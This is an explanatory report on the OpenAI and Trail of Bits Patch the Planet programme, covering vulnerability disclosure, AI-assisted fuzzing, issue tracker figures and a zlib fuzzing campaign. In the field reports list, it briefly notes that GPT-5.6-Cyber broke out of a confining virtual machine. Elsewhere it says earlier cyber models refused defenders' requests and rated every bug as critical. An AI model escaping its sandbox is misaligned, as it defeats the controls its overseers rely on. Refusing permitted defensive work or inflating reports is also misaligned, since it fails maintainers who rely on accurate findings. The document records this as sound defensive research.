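# Patch the Planet: the OpenAI and Trail of Bits programme to find and fix bugs in open-source software

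## Open-source maintenance, software vulnerabilities and the organisations involved

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 to find and fix security flaws in widely used open-source software. Security engineers search a project's code with OpenAI's models, check each suspected flaw by hand, and write fixes with the project's maintainers. The programme is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity effort.

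### Open-source software

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and reuse under a public licence. Companies rely on it heavily because copying a working compression routine or encryption library is free. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, open source underlies an estimated 70–90% of modern software. Programmers call the original project "upstream" and the products and copies that build on it "downstream". For example, the Python project is upstream of the copy of Python that comes with a Linux distribution.

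A maintainer decides what changes enter a project and answers its bug reports, often unpaid. Most projects have few people to do this work. At the programme's launch, OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). The figure covers writing code rather than reading bug reports, but largely the same people do both, because judging whether a reported flaw is real requires knowing the code.

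A flaw in an open-source component reaches every product that contains it. In December 2021 the public learned that Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write logs, would fetch and run an attacker's code when it logged a specially written line of text. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log such a line, for instance by typing it into a login form. The library's volunteer maintainers released a fix that month, but companies spent far longer working out which of their products contained Log4j.

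### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. A calendar that shows one user's appointments to another has a vulnerability, whereas printing dates in the wrong order would be only a bug. One of the worst outcomes is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's machine over a network, as the Log4j vulnerability allowed.

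Suppose a library for reading image files relies on the width stated at the top of each file without checking it. A researcher makes a file that declares a width of ten pixels but supplies ten thousand, and the library writes the surplus over neighbouring memory. The researcher might work for a security company or hunt bugs for cash rewards. A criminal could also find the bug and tell nobody. The researcher keeps the smallest file that triggers the bug as a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a vulnerability is real.

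The researcher then reports the vulnerability privately to the maintainers and waits for a fix before publishing it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. During an embargo the maintainers may warn a few outsiders, such as Linux distributions, so that their updates are ready on the day the vulnerability is published. Many researchers set a limit, commonly 90 days, after which they publish with or without a fix.

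The maintainers then triage the reports, sorting them into real, false and duplicate, and set the severity of the real ones. For the image library, they would run the proof of concept, look for earlier reports of the same bug, and ask who could send such a file. Some projects have already addressed that last question in a threat model, a document describing who might attack the project, what they control, and which bugs therefore count as vulnerabilities. If image files are untrusted under the threat model, the bug counts as a vulnerability. If the crash happens only when the programmer using the library passes it a nonsensical setting, no attacker can cause it, and the report is a false positive even though the crash is real.

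The researcher or a maintainer then writes the patch. Contributors usually propose changes to open-source code through pull requests, which a maintainer merges if they accept them. Here the pull request might add a test and one line that compares the declared width with the data that follows. Because a public pull request would reveal the flaw, maintainers often prepare embargoed fixes in a private copy of the code. If the project has another maintainer, they review the patch for mistakes and check that it doesn't break normal behaviour.

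The maintainers then release a new version and publish an advisory, normally with a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability. CVE-2026-15903, for example, identifies a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) traces it to a compiler that skipped a safety check when converting values to integers. An undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number, and if a program used that number as a position in a list, V8 could omit the check that the position was inside the list. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. OpenAI's researchers found the flaw with one of the company's models, confirmed it and reported it to Google, which fixed it.

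Installing the new version is up to everyone downstream. Distributions repackage it, vendors rebuild their products, and administrators and home users install the updates. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the patch fixed. Even OpenAI, which controls its own machines, found a gap between the patches its engineers had merged and the fixes running across its fleet.

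A timely patch can also block an attack already in preparation. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a Firefox flaw that the company's staff found with GPT-5.5 during safety evaluations. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays hackers for working attacks, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the patch.

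### How researchers look for bugs

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer for the image library would alter bytes in valid pictures thousands of times a second and save any altered picture that caused a crash. It needs a harness, the code that connects a fuzzer to the part of the program under test. Here, the harness would be a few lines that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the image decoder.

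Variant analysis is the search for new bugs that share the cause of a known one. If a library's PNG reader used a false width from a file without checking it, its GIF reader may well do the same. In differential testing, an engineer gives the same input to several implementations of one standard and investigates any differences in the results. When one encryption library accepts a certificate that another rejects, at least one of them may have a bug.

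All of these methods predate language models, but their use was limited by the labour they required, especially for writing harnesses and the code that lets different programs take the same tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now does much of that work. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs programs and responds to the results. Its /goal feature lets it work alone towards a stated success condition, such as "reach every function in this decoder with the fuzzer". OpenAI reports that Trail of Bits engineers used repeated /goal runs to build a fuzzing setup covering dozens of entry points in less than a day, which by the firm's own estimate would have taken at least several weeks by hand.

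### Why cheap discovery moves the work to triage and repair

A model can produce a plausible bug report in minutes, but handling one has not sped up comparably, because somebody must still reproduce the bug, compare the report with the threat model, and answer for the patch. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose" of findings that leaves already-stretched maintainers to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false positives. By August 2026, OpenAI had used a single model to find over 400 vulnerabilities in one operating system kernel, each of which could let a user gain privileges they should not have.

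The best figures on raw findings come from OpenAI's search of its own systems, for which it mobilised more than 250 people. Codex sorted the findings in batches, and OpenAI identified 37% of them as duplicates. Agents then tried to trigger the suspected flaws in running copies of the software and succeeded with 19.5% of findings. After that test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Some tests failed only because the copy of the software lacked a component or a setting, so a failed test did not prove a finding false. Whoever receives an unchecked list still has to work out which findings are real. A project with two volunteers cannot take staff off other work to do this, as OpenAI could, so Patch the Planet has a paid engineer check the model's findings before they reach the maintainer.

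Users who install the fixes also face growing pressure. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses in those attacks was new, and finding more bugs upstream does little for organisations that have yet to install older fixes.

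### Daybreak and its models

OpenAI announced Daybreak in a launch post dated 11 May 2026, which appears in Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The initiative combined OpenAI's language models with Codex to help organisations find, patch and check flaws in their software, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. Both outlets presented it as a reply to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing.

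Daybreak gives users different levels of access depending on how much OpenAI trusts them. A request to write a working attack may come from a defender testing a patch or from a criminal, so OpenAI's ordinary models refuse many such requests. At launch there were three levels: standard GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for a smaller group of vetted users. Codex Security, a companion tool, scans a codebase, tests suspected flaws and proposes fixes. SiliconANGLE, citing OpenAI's figures, reported that the tool scanned more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code) between its research preview in March and late June 2026, and that human reviewers marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed.

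On 22 June OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside Patch the Planet. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says the company aimed to go beyond finding vulnerabilities and automate patching. The new model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for standard GPT-5.5, though both scores are now outdated.

Daybreak's early finds included a 23-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that could give an ordinary local user full control of the machine. OpenAI also counted hundreds of issues in the Linux kernel. Its model automatically generated proofs of concept for some of them, including 24 working exploits that let a local user gain higher privileges.

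OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, along with two new access tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red gives them the specialised cyber models. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0% of them, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had frustrated researchers. But it did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to shorter, less detailed reports, which are a significant drawback for maintainers who have to act on them.

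### Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Calif

Trail of Bits audits software for clients and publishes much of what it learns. Its recent subjects include WhatsApp's Private Inference feature and the AI browser Comet. For Patch the Planet, it has written a series of field reports, each describing the methods and results of one part of the programme; one explains how its engineers use /goal. The firm committed its entire security research organisation to the opening phase, and it gives each project it selects a week of an engineer's time. Dan Guido, its founder and chief executive, said in Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026), a paid podcast interview, that the engineers spend as much time on matters such as a project's architecture and development process as on finding and fixing bugs.

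HackerOne runs a platform where organisations receive vulnerability reports from outside researchers and pay rewards for them, so it routinely sorts such reports. Calif is a security research company whose staff used Codex to find several flaws in the operating system FreeBSD and confirm them with working attacks. OpenAI brought both in to help with triage, coordinated disclosure and further searches.

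### AI cyber capability in December 2026

Models have improved considerably since the programme began. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI then built harder networks, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

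Zero Energy, an AISI test network, has no weak path for models to find, unlike AISI's earlier ones. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. A model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login for the company's Windows systems. Given no guidance beyond the objective, it must recover a scrambled form of the password of the research division's chief administrator. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments and built their own tools,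 which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. One Windows protection against password theft was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in. The test is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would go against a company whose staff are watching, but much stronger evidence that a model can do original security research without help.

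That ability is close to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical, and AISI said its results support the rating. GPT-5.6-Cyber was one level lower, at High.

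FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, is a more direct measure for a bug-finding programme because models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Patch the Planet's first results came from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is older than both models.

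## How Patch the Planet works and what it has counted so far

Patch the Planet offers open-source projects free security work. OpenAI pays for the researchers and supplies the models, and Trail of Bits supplies the engineers who work with each project. Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, roughly a fifth of its workforce, to a five-day opening sprint, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. Dan Guido told the magazine that Trail of Bits plans to continue the work long-term, with OpenAI's funding and unmetered access to its models.

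Patch the Planet aims to find and fix security bugs before the expected flood of reports arrives, and to reduce maintainers' workload in the long run, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026).

By launch day more than 30 projects had committed to take part, and the sprint covered 19. These included the Go and Python languages, the web server freenginx, the messaging app SimpleX, and cURL, a program and library for transferring data over networks.

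### An engagement from application to handover

Maintainers apply through a short online form. Trail of Bits aims the offer at software "the world depends on", and selected projects get a week with an engineer. A waiting list was already growing in the programme's first week.

The engineer starts by asking the maintainer where help would be most useful. Possible answers, according to OpenAI, are checking suspected vulnerabilities, writing patches, improving the automated system that builds and tests the code, or longer-term security engineering. A project with hundreds of unread AI-written reports may gain more from someone who sorts them than from a new search for bugs. The engineer also learns from the maintainer what earlier reviews covered, a step that one maintainer singled out for praise on the programme's page.

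The engineers then search for bugs. At launch, they used Codex with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI reports that this model scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of long searches for vulnerabilities in complex software, modestly above the 63.1% for standard GPT-5.5. Besides fuzzing, variant analysis and differential testing, the engineers had Codex write tests from a project's own specifications and from published internet standards. These tests check that a promised behaviour holds for many inputs, for example that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

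The variant search filters its findings in several stages before a person sees them. The system extracts the pattern behind each old CVE, and a separate Codex run then looks for related flaws in the target code. If a run finds nothing, it stops there. Otherwise, the candidate must pass two agent checks for false positives, a check for duplicates, and a final decision on whether to report it. An engineer then confirms the remaining candidates by hand.

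Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes three techniques for Codex's /goal feature that several engineers arrived at independently in the programme's first weeks. Their main lesson was to write the prompt as a set of success criteria rather than as instructions. In one case, Codex had to turn every past CVE of a project into a rule for Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns. Each rule had to match the vulnerable version of the code but not the patched one. A computer can check this, so the agent can keep revising a rule until it works. The finished rules flagged 11 possible variants across several projects.

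In another run, Codex found two potential high-severity flaws in Keycloak, a server that manages logins for other applications. Both were in its code for SAML, a standard for signing in to many services with one account. The flaws could let a user gain unauthorized privileges.

Trail of Bits engineers then check every security finding by hand before it goes to a maintainer. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. Reassessing severity matters because Trail of Bits found in the first week that models rate everything as critical without explicit guidance.

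The firm considers duplicates the easiest of these problems. Even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones, especially if both point to specific lines of code. False positives and inflated severity are harder to identify, because the judgement often depends on the threat model rather than the code. Trail of Bits has a general tool, fp-check, for filtering false positives, but says it helps only up to a point. Written guidance from the project worked much better. Security documentation from PyCA, which maintains Python's `cryptography` library, sharply reduced false positives among the candidates there. The most consistent results came from projects with a file, usually named AGENTS.md, that tells AI agents which documents to consult. Maintainers can write such a file without joining the programme, and it would improve the reports they get from anyone who uses an AI agent.

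Once a finding is confirmed, the engineer usually writes a patch and submits it in the form the maintainer prefers. Some maintainers prefer to write the patches themselves. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged all eight fixes for one group of reports within hours. In either case, the maintainer decides whether to merge a patch.

The maintainer also controls disclosure, and reports go through whatever channel the project already uses, such as HackerOne, a private mailing list or GitHub's security advisories. OpenAI followed the same principle in October when it proposed a process, based on its experience with PHP, for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once. Some companies would learn of a flaw before the public, and maintainers would make the final decision about which companies, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz,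 2026).

### What the projects keep

Guido told WIRED that "only about half the time was spent finding bugs", and his engineers went after those that were both severe and easy to discover. They spent the other half adapting AI agents to each codebase and teaching the maintainers to use them. Guido also described an even split to Risky Bulletin, but there he counted fixing bugs along with finding them, so neither statement shows how long the patches took. The week of work on each project is not a full audit, and subtler flaws may remain.

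Participating projects receive a six-month ChatGPT Pro subscription, conditional access to Codex Security, and OpenAI API credits that they can spend on core development, automating maintenance and preparing releases. They can use this support to run AI workflows that Trail of Bits has built for deduplication, triage and patching.

Some of what the engineers leave behind will remain useful after the subscription ends because it doesn't need a language model. This includes fuzzing harnesses, extra tests, threat models and zizmor, a scanner for insecure build scripts that Trail of Bits developed and added to python.org's automated checks. The triage and patching workflows do need a model, so a project that comes to depend on them will eventually have to pay for one or find another sponsor.

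### The first week

In the first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 public pull requests across the 19 projects, and maintainers had merged 37 of them (58%) by the time of the launch post. The firm also filed 51 public issues (tickets on a project's GitHub page), of which 19 (37%) had closed with a fix. Adding the two totals could count some bugs twice, because a ticket and the pull request that closes it can concern the same bug. Twenty-five engineers working for five days provide 125 engineer-days, or between six and seven per project, slightly more than the one engineer-week offered to later applicants.

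These figures leave out much of the security work. Several projects accept vulnerability reports only through private channels, and most of those reports were still secret when Trail of Bits published its tally. Serious vulnerabilities are the most likely to be missing because maintainers handle them under embargo.

However, many of the pull requests did not fix vulnerabilities. In RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries, the engineers proposed new features as well as corrections. For PyPI, the site that distributes Python packages, they wrote a clearer confirmation message for administrators who quarantine a package. They also fixed how SimpleX counts its storage use. Trail of Bits wrote, "Arguably, our best contributions are not even bug or security fixes."

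The most widely repeated result, "hundreds" of bugs, is the vaguest. One of OpenAI's two posts on 22 June said the team had "identified hundreds of security issues", while the other said the sprint "surfaced hundreds of issues for review". Issues for review are candidates, and some will turn out to be false. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* nevertheless reported that the engineers had discovered hundreds of legitimate bugs. Most of the reports were still private, so outsiders could not check which description was right.

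### The tracker

Trail of Bits also publishes a running count on the programme's page. It covers 72 codebases but fewer projects, because some projects have more than one codebase.

| Stage | Number | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Awaiting a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch written, still open | 207 | 10% |
| Patch written and merged | 472 | 23% |

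Maintainers have therefore merged a patch for 23% of the reported issues, and about 70% of the patches that exist (472 of 679).

The 23% probably understates the share of real bugs that have a fix, and it does not measure accuracy. A more detailed version of the tracker, Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, describes the reports as "potential bugs" and notes that the total includes reports closed during triage. The tracker has no category for closed reports, but its categories add up to the total, so most of the closed reports are presumably among the 1,376 "awaiting a patch", even though that group is labelled "reported + confirmed". Some of those 1,376 will never need a patch. Outsiders cannot calculate the false-positive rate because Trail of Bits does not give the number of closed reports.

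The 70% is also not an acceptance rate. The other 30% of patches are still open, and maintainers may still merge or refuse them. The tracker has no category for refused patches, so it cannot show how often maintainers refuse one.

The merged fixes are very unevenly spread. About 225 of the 466 in the detailed list are for Scapy, a Python tool for building and analysing network packets. About 45 are for vLLM, software for running language models on servers, and 21 are for cURL. Without Scapy, the average is between three and four merged fixes per codebase.

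Many of the Scapy fixes also address similar bugs in different protocols, where a short or malformed packet stops Scapy from capturing any more traffic. These bugs matter to someone who relies on Scapy to monitor a network, but dozens of similar entries amount to less than the same number of independent discoveries.

Severity varies just as much. One high-severity fix in freenginx stops an oversized request from writing past the end of a block of memory. Another, in SimpleX's chat app, addresses a flaw that let group administrators promote people to owner. The least severe entries are marked "info", such as one for documentation that wrongly described some private data as encrypted. The ratings are also uneven. Two Scapy entries describe captures that stop after a short packet in TACACS, a protocol for logging in to network equipment, but one is rated high and the other medium.

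The detailed version has slightly lower totals than the programme's page, with 70 codebases and 2,036 reports. Both versions list 679 written patches, but in the detailed one 466 are merged and 213 are open. The differences are consistent with two snapshots taken a short time apart.

Neither version gives a date for its totals. Copies stored in August and in the autumn of 2026 show the same numbers, so the totals date from August at the latest and don't show whether maintainers have since caught up or fallen further behind. They include work from before the launch, since reports peaked at 224 on 2 June, almost three weeks before OpenAI announced the programme.

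### Daybreak's own findings

OpenAI's launch post also listed vulnerabilities from the wider Daybreak effort, and press reports often combined these with Patch the Planet's results. OpenAI's own researchers found most of them, in operating systems and browsers. The tracker's list of merged fixes has no entries for the products below.

GPT-5.5-Cyber picked out the security-relevant parts of the Linux kernel's more than 30 million lines of code, flagged possible flaws and tested them on running systems. Besides the 24 privilege exploits, it produced eight proofs of concept that leaked kernel pointers. These addresses show where the kernel keeps things in memory, which makes other attacks easier.

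The 23-year-old OpenBSD flaw was a use-after-free, meaning the kernel kept using a piece of memory after freeing it. It was in the code for semaphores, which programs use to take turns with a shared resource. In FreeBSD, OpenAI's researchers confirmed 34 vulnerabilities and wrote seven proofs of concept that gave a local user higher privileges.

OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. Three had been in the code for only days before the researchers found them and Google fixed them. Fixing a flaw that early can keep it out of the versions most people use. About a week's work on WebKit, the engine behind Safari, turned up more than ten exploitable vulnerabilities. The Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched just before Pwn2Own Berlin was in the browser's support for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs inside a web page. Nobody demonstrated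 a working Firefox attack at the contest.

Codex Security has separate figures. OpenAI says that by late June, automated checks had marked more than 500,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, across more than 30,000 codebases. That total includes private code, and human reviewers had confirmed far fewer fixes. OpenAI told WIRED that it had subsidised use of the tool "to the tune of 20 trillion tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process).

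The boundary between Daybreak and Patch the Planet is partly a matter of labelling. Calif's work on FreeBSD appeared under Daybreak in June, but in October OpenAI credited Calif's discovery of a critical PHP flaw to Patch the Planet. By then, besides Trail of Bits' week-long engagements, the programme included helping maintainers and security companies prepare for a disclosure.

### The field reports

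Trail of Bits promised at the launch to publish its methods as disclosures cleared. Its programme page lists four posts that followed the announcement:

- *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, from 2 July, describes a search for bugs in a widely used compression library.
- *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, from 28 July, explains the three prompting techniques and includes the prompts.
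- *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers use to confine software.
- *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?* introduces two plugins, one for having agents write patches and one for checking whether a patch has broken something else.

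## Fuzzing the zlib compression library

zlib is a free library that compresses data and restores it exactly. Jean-loup Gailly wrote the compression half and Mark Adler, who still runs the project, wrote the decompression half. According to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* (2026), the project's home page, it is an integral part of libpng, a library for PNG images. Java has included it since version 1.1 of its development kit, and Python's standard library has had an interface to it since version 1.5. Some products also copy zlib's source code straight into their own, including into firmware, and updating the operating system does not replace those copies.

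zlib's compression method, deflate, replaces a repeated passage with a reference such as "go back 500 bytes and copy 20". A decompressor has to follow these references in files that strangers made. If a reference points too far back and the code fails to notice, the program reads memory it should not.

### Earlier reviews

zlib has had several professional reviews. In 2016 Mozilla paid for an automated audit, which Dinaburg and Cuoq (2016), in *Zlib Automated Security Assessment*, describe. Dinaburg worked for Trail of Bits, so the firm already knew the library. Its tools tested four functions, each for two weeks on a 48-core machine, and found no memory errors. A second company, TrustInSoft, helped to find five places where zlib relied on behaviour that the C language leaves undefined.

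Between December 2025 and January 2026, six auditors from 7ASecurity spent 32 working days reviewing zlib's source code and testing the running code. *Pentest Report* (Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) lists ten findings, five of them vulnerabilities. The auditors rated only one finding as high severity, and it affects only copies of zlib built for systems that lack a common text-formatting function.

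The bugs that survive such reviews tend to need a rare combination of settings and data. One was in the compression code for 13 years before anyone reported it, according to a note by zlib's developers that Helmert (2022) quotes in a Gentoo Linux bug report. It required a particular compression option and an unusual input with many distant repeats. Ormandy (2022) reports in *zlib memory corruption on deflate (i.e. compress)* that he found the same bug while investigating a compressor that kept crashing, then learned that a patch had been public since 2018 but had never made it into a release. A program that tries millions of inputs may hit by chance a combination that a person reading the code can easily miss.

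### How a fuzzer finds a bug

In a made-up file format, every file must begin with the letters Z and C, which the decoder checks one at a time. The third byte gives the number of bytes that follow, and the decoder copies that many into a block of memory with room for 16.

A fuzzer that tries random files gets both letters right about once in 65,536 attempts (256 × 256). A coverage-guided fuzzer records which code each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches new code. After about 256 attempts, it produces a file beginning with Z, which gets the decoder to its second check. The fuzzer saves that file and alters copies of it, and after about 256 more attempts, one of them begins with ZC. This takes about 512 attempts instead of 65,536, assuming for simplicity that each attempt changes only the byte that matters.

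Most values of the third byte are above 16, so the fuzzer soon makes the decoder write past the end of the block. With a value of 17, the decoder overwrites only one neighbouring byte, and the program may carry on normally. Engineers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when an error occurs. AddressSanitizer (ASan) puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and halts the program when it touches one. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) catches operations with no defined result in C, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. MemorySanitizer catches the use of memory that the program never filled. *A case of a curious LibTIFF 4.0.3 + zlib 1.2.8 memory disclosure* describes how the researcher j00ru used MemorySanitizer to find that zlib and the image library LibTIFF could together disclose leftover memory.

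A fuzzer given one valid file as a seed input can skip the search for Z and C. Seeds save far more work with zlib, because a valid gzip file needs a header, consistent code tables and a correct checksum.

However, no input can reach code that the compiler left out. If the decoder's support for an older version of the format is off by default, an engineer has to compile a second copy, called a build variant, with that support switched on. zlib has many such compile-time options, including `PKZIP_BUG_WORKAROUND`.

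### The campaign of summer 2026

Trail of Bits gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the narrow goal of finding remotely exploitable bugs in zlib, without instructions on how to find them. The model ran in Codex with the /goal feature, which kept the objective in place over several hours of work. Earlier models given the same goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious, with mediocre results. GPT-5.5-Cyber concluded that reading such a heavily reviewed library was a poor use of tokens, so it set out to test the running code instead.

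It compiled zlib with ASan and UBSan and turned the project's existing edge-case tests into seeds. It also built variants with options such as `PKZIP_BUG_WORKAROUND` enabled. The next zlib release corrected code tables that were slightly too small when that option is enabled, but the release notes do not credit anyone with finding the error.

The model then wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, the functions and small programs through which data enters the library. Some were central, such as `inflate`, the main decompression function. Others were in side projects that come with zlib, such as MiniZip, which handles ZIP archives. The 7ASecurity audit had excluded these because third parties wrote them. The 2016 audit had not reached any of the code behind another entry point, `inflateBack`.

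The most successful harness tested how zlib handles backpressure, which occurs when the operating system cannot accept more data. Suppose a program compresses a log and sends it over a network connection faster than the other end reads it, so the system's buffer fills up. On a "non-blocking" connection, the system doesn't make the program wait, but accepts part of the data, or none, and the program has to try again later. zlib must then keep track of where it stopped. For example, when a program skips ahead in a compressed file, zlib fills the gap with zeros and, according to a comment in Chromium's copy of the code, counts the zeros written so far in case of a stall. A mistake in this bookkeeping only matters after a write has stalled or failed.

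zlib already had a harness in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. According to Trail of Bits, that harness passes random inputs to the `gz` functions, which read and write compressed files. GPT-5.5-Cyber's harness also controlled how the operating system responded, and so put zlib into valid states that input data alone could not create. If every write succeeds, OSS-Fuzz can run for years without reaching those states. Trail of Bits gave no coverage percentages for either harness, so it is unclear how much more of zlib the new one tested overall.

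### When a crash is not a vulnerability

Early in the campaign, the model made `inflateBack` crash. This function fetches compressed data by calling a function that the surrounding program supplies, and it crashed because a function it tried to call was missing. A malicious file alone could not cause this, because the surrounding program chooses those functions and would have had to set up an extremely unlikely state. The model logged the crash as unreachable and moved on, whereas Trail of Bits says weaker models tend to report such crashes.

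The firm attributes this restraint partly to the goal's strict definition of a reportable finding. Without such a definition, an agent confidently reports bugs where a program has misused the library or where zlib has correctly returned an error for a damaged file. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, considered the model's judgement of crashes more important than its harnesses, because judging crashes takes up much of an expert's time.

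Experts also disagree about what counts as reachable. After 7ASecurity published its high-severity finding, Josefsson (2026) asked in *Re: zlib security audit by 7asecurity* whether anyone knew of a real system that used the required build. Within three hours, Janiyan (2026) named a 2005 version of Apple's OS X for which he still packaged software. The flaw was therefore reachable, but on very few machines.

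Severity ratings can vary even more. In 2016 Dinaburg and Cuoq found that code in one zlib file calculated memory addresses outside the proper range, and they rated the flaw as low severity. Ten years later a similar flaw in a related file received a CVE with a critical rating. zlib's developers fixed it but considered the rating overstated, because the addresses return to the proper range before the code uses them.

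### One session for each part of the library

A single long run left much of zlib untested. Trail of Bits reported later in July that Codex kept returning to the areas it had found first. When the engineers required Codex to cover more of the code, it focused on coverage and did a poor job of finding bugs.

The engineers eventually took coverage out of the prompt. Codex first surveyed the whole codebase and picked the five most promising attack surfaces, meaning parts of the library that an attacker's data can reach. The engineers then started a separate session to look for bugs in each, plus a sixth to search the rest of the code. Trail of Bits says this worked "drastically better" but gives no bug counts for either arrangement. Some of the improvement could have come from extra computing time, since six sessions may use more than one.

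### A day against two to three weeks

Trail of Bits estimated that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks to build by hand what the model built in under a day. OpenAI gave higher figures, at least several weeks and "dozens" of entry points, apparently for the same campaign.

Trail of Bits is well placed to judge how long a harness takes to write, though OpenAI was paying for its work. Its 2016 audit provides a rough check on its estimate. The audit took five days of effort and produced harnesses for four functions. At that rate, a dozen would have taken about 15 working days, or three weeks. The match may be partly luck, since the five days also included analysing the source code for undefined behaviour.

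Nobody has published a controlled comparison. Such a comparison would give several experts and several runs of the model the same version of zlib and the same definition of a valid bug, then count confirmed findings and hours of human work. The estimate covers only building the fuzzing setup, not the time engineers spent writing the goal, checking the results and dealing with zlib's maintainers. Trail of Bits did not say how much the computing cost. zlib may also be an unusually successful case, because the firm says some runs on other heavily audited projects reported no bugs.

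### What zlib has fixed

In early July Trail of Bits promised to publish the findings and the full harness once zlib had released fixes. zlib 1.4 came out on 4 November 2026, and its release notes name Trail of Bits as a source of eight findings.

| Part of zlib | Flaw |
|---|---|
| `gzwrite` | Could write past a block of memory after a failed write |
| `inflateSync` | Could set aside one byte for a buffer that later data would overrun |
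| `inflatePrime` | Could make zlib read memory before the start of its input |
| `deflatePrime` | Repeated calls could write past the end of a buffer |
| `gzdopen` | Used the wrong flag to stop newly started programs inheriting an open file |
| `gzopen` | Could erase an existing file on some systems when asked to create a new one |
| miniunz, an unzipping program | Could write files anywhere on a Windows machine |
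| iostream2, an add-on for C++ programs | Trusts a length stored in a file, so a crafted file can write past a buffer |

The developers fixed the first seven. They left iostream2 as it was and told users to switch to its successor.

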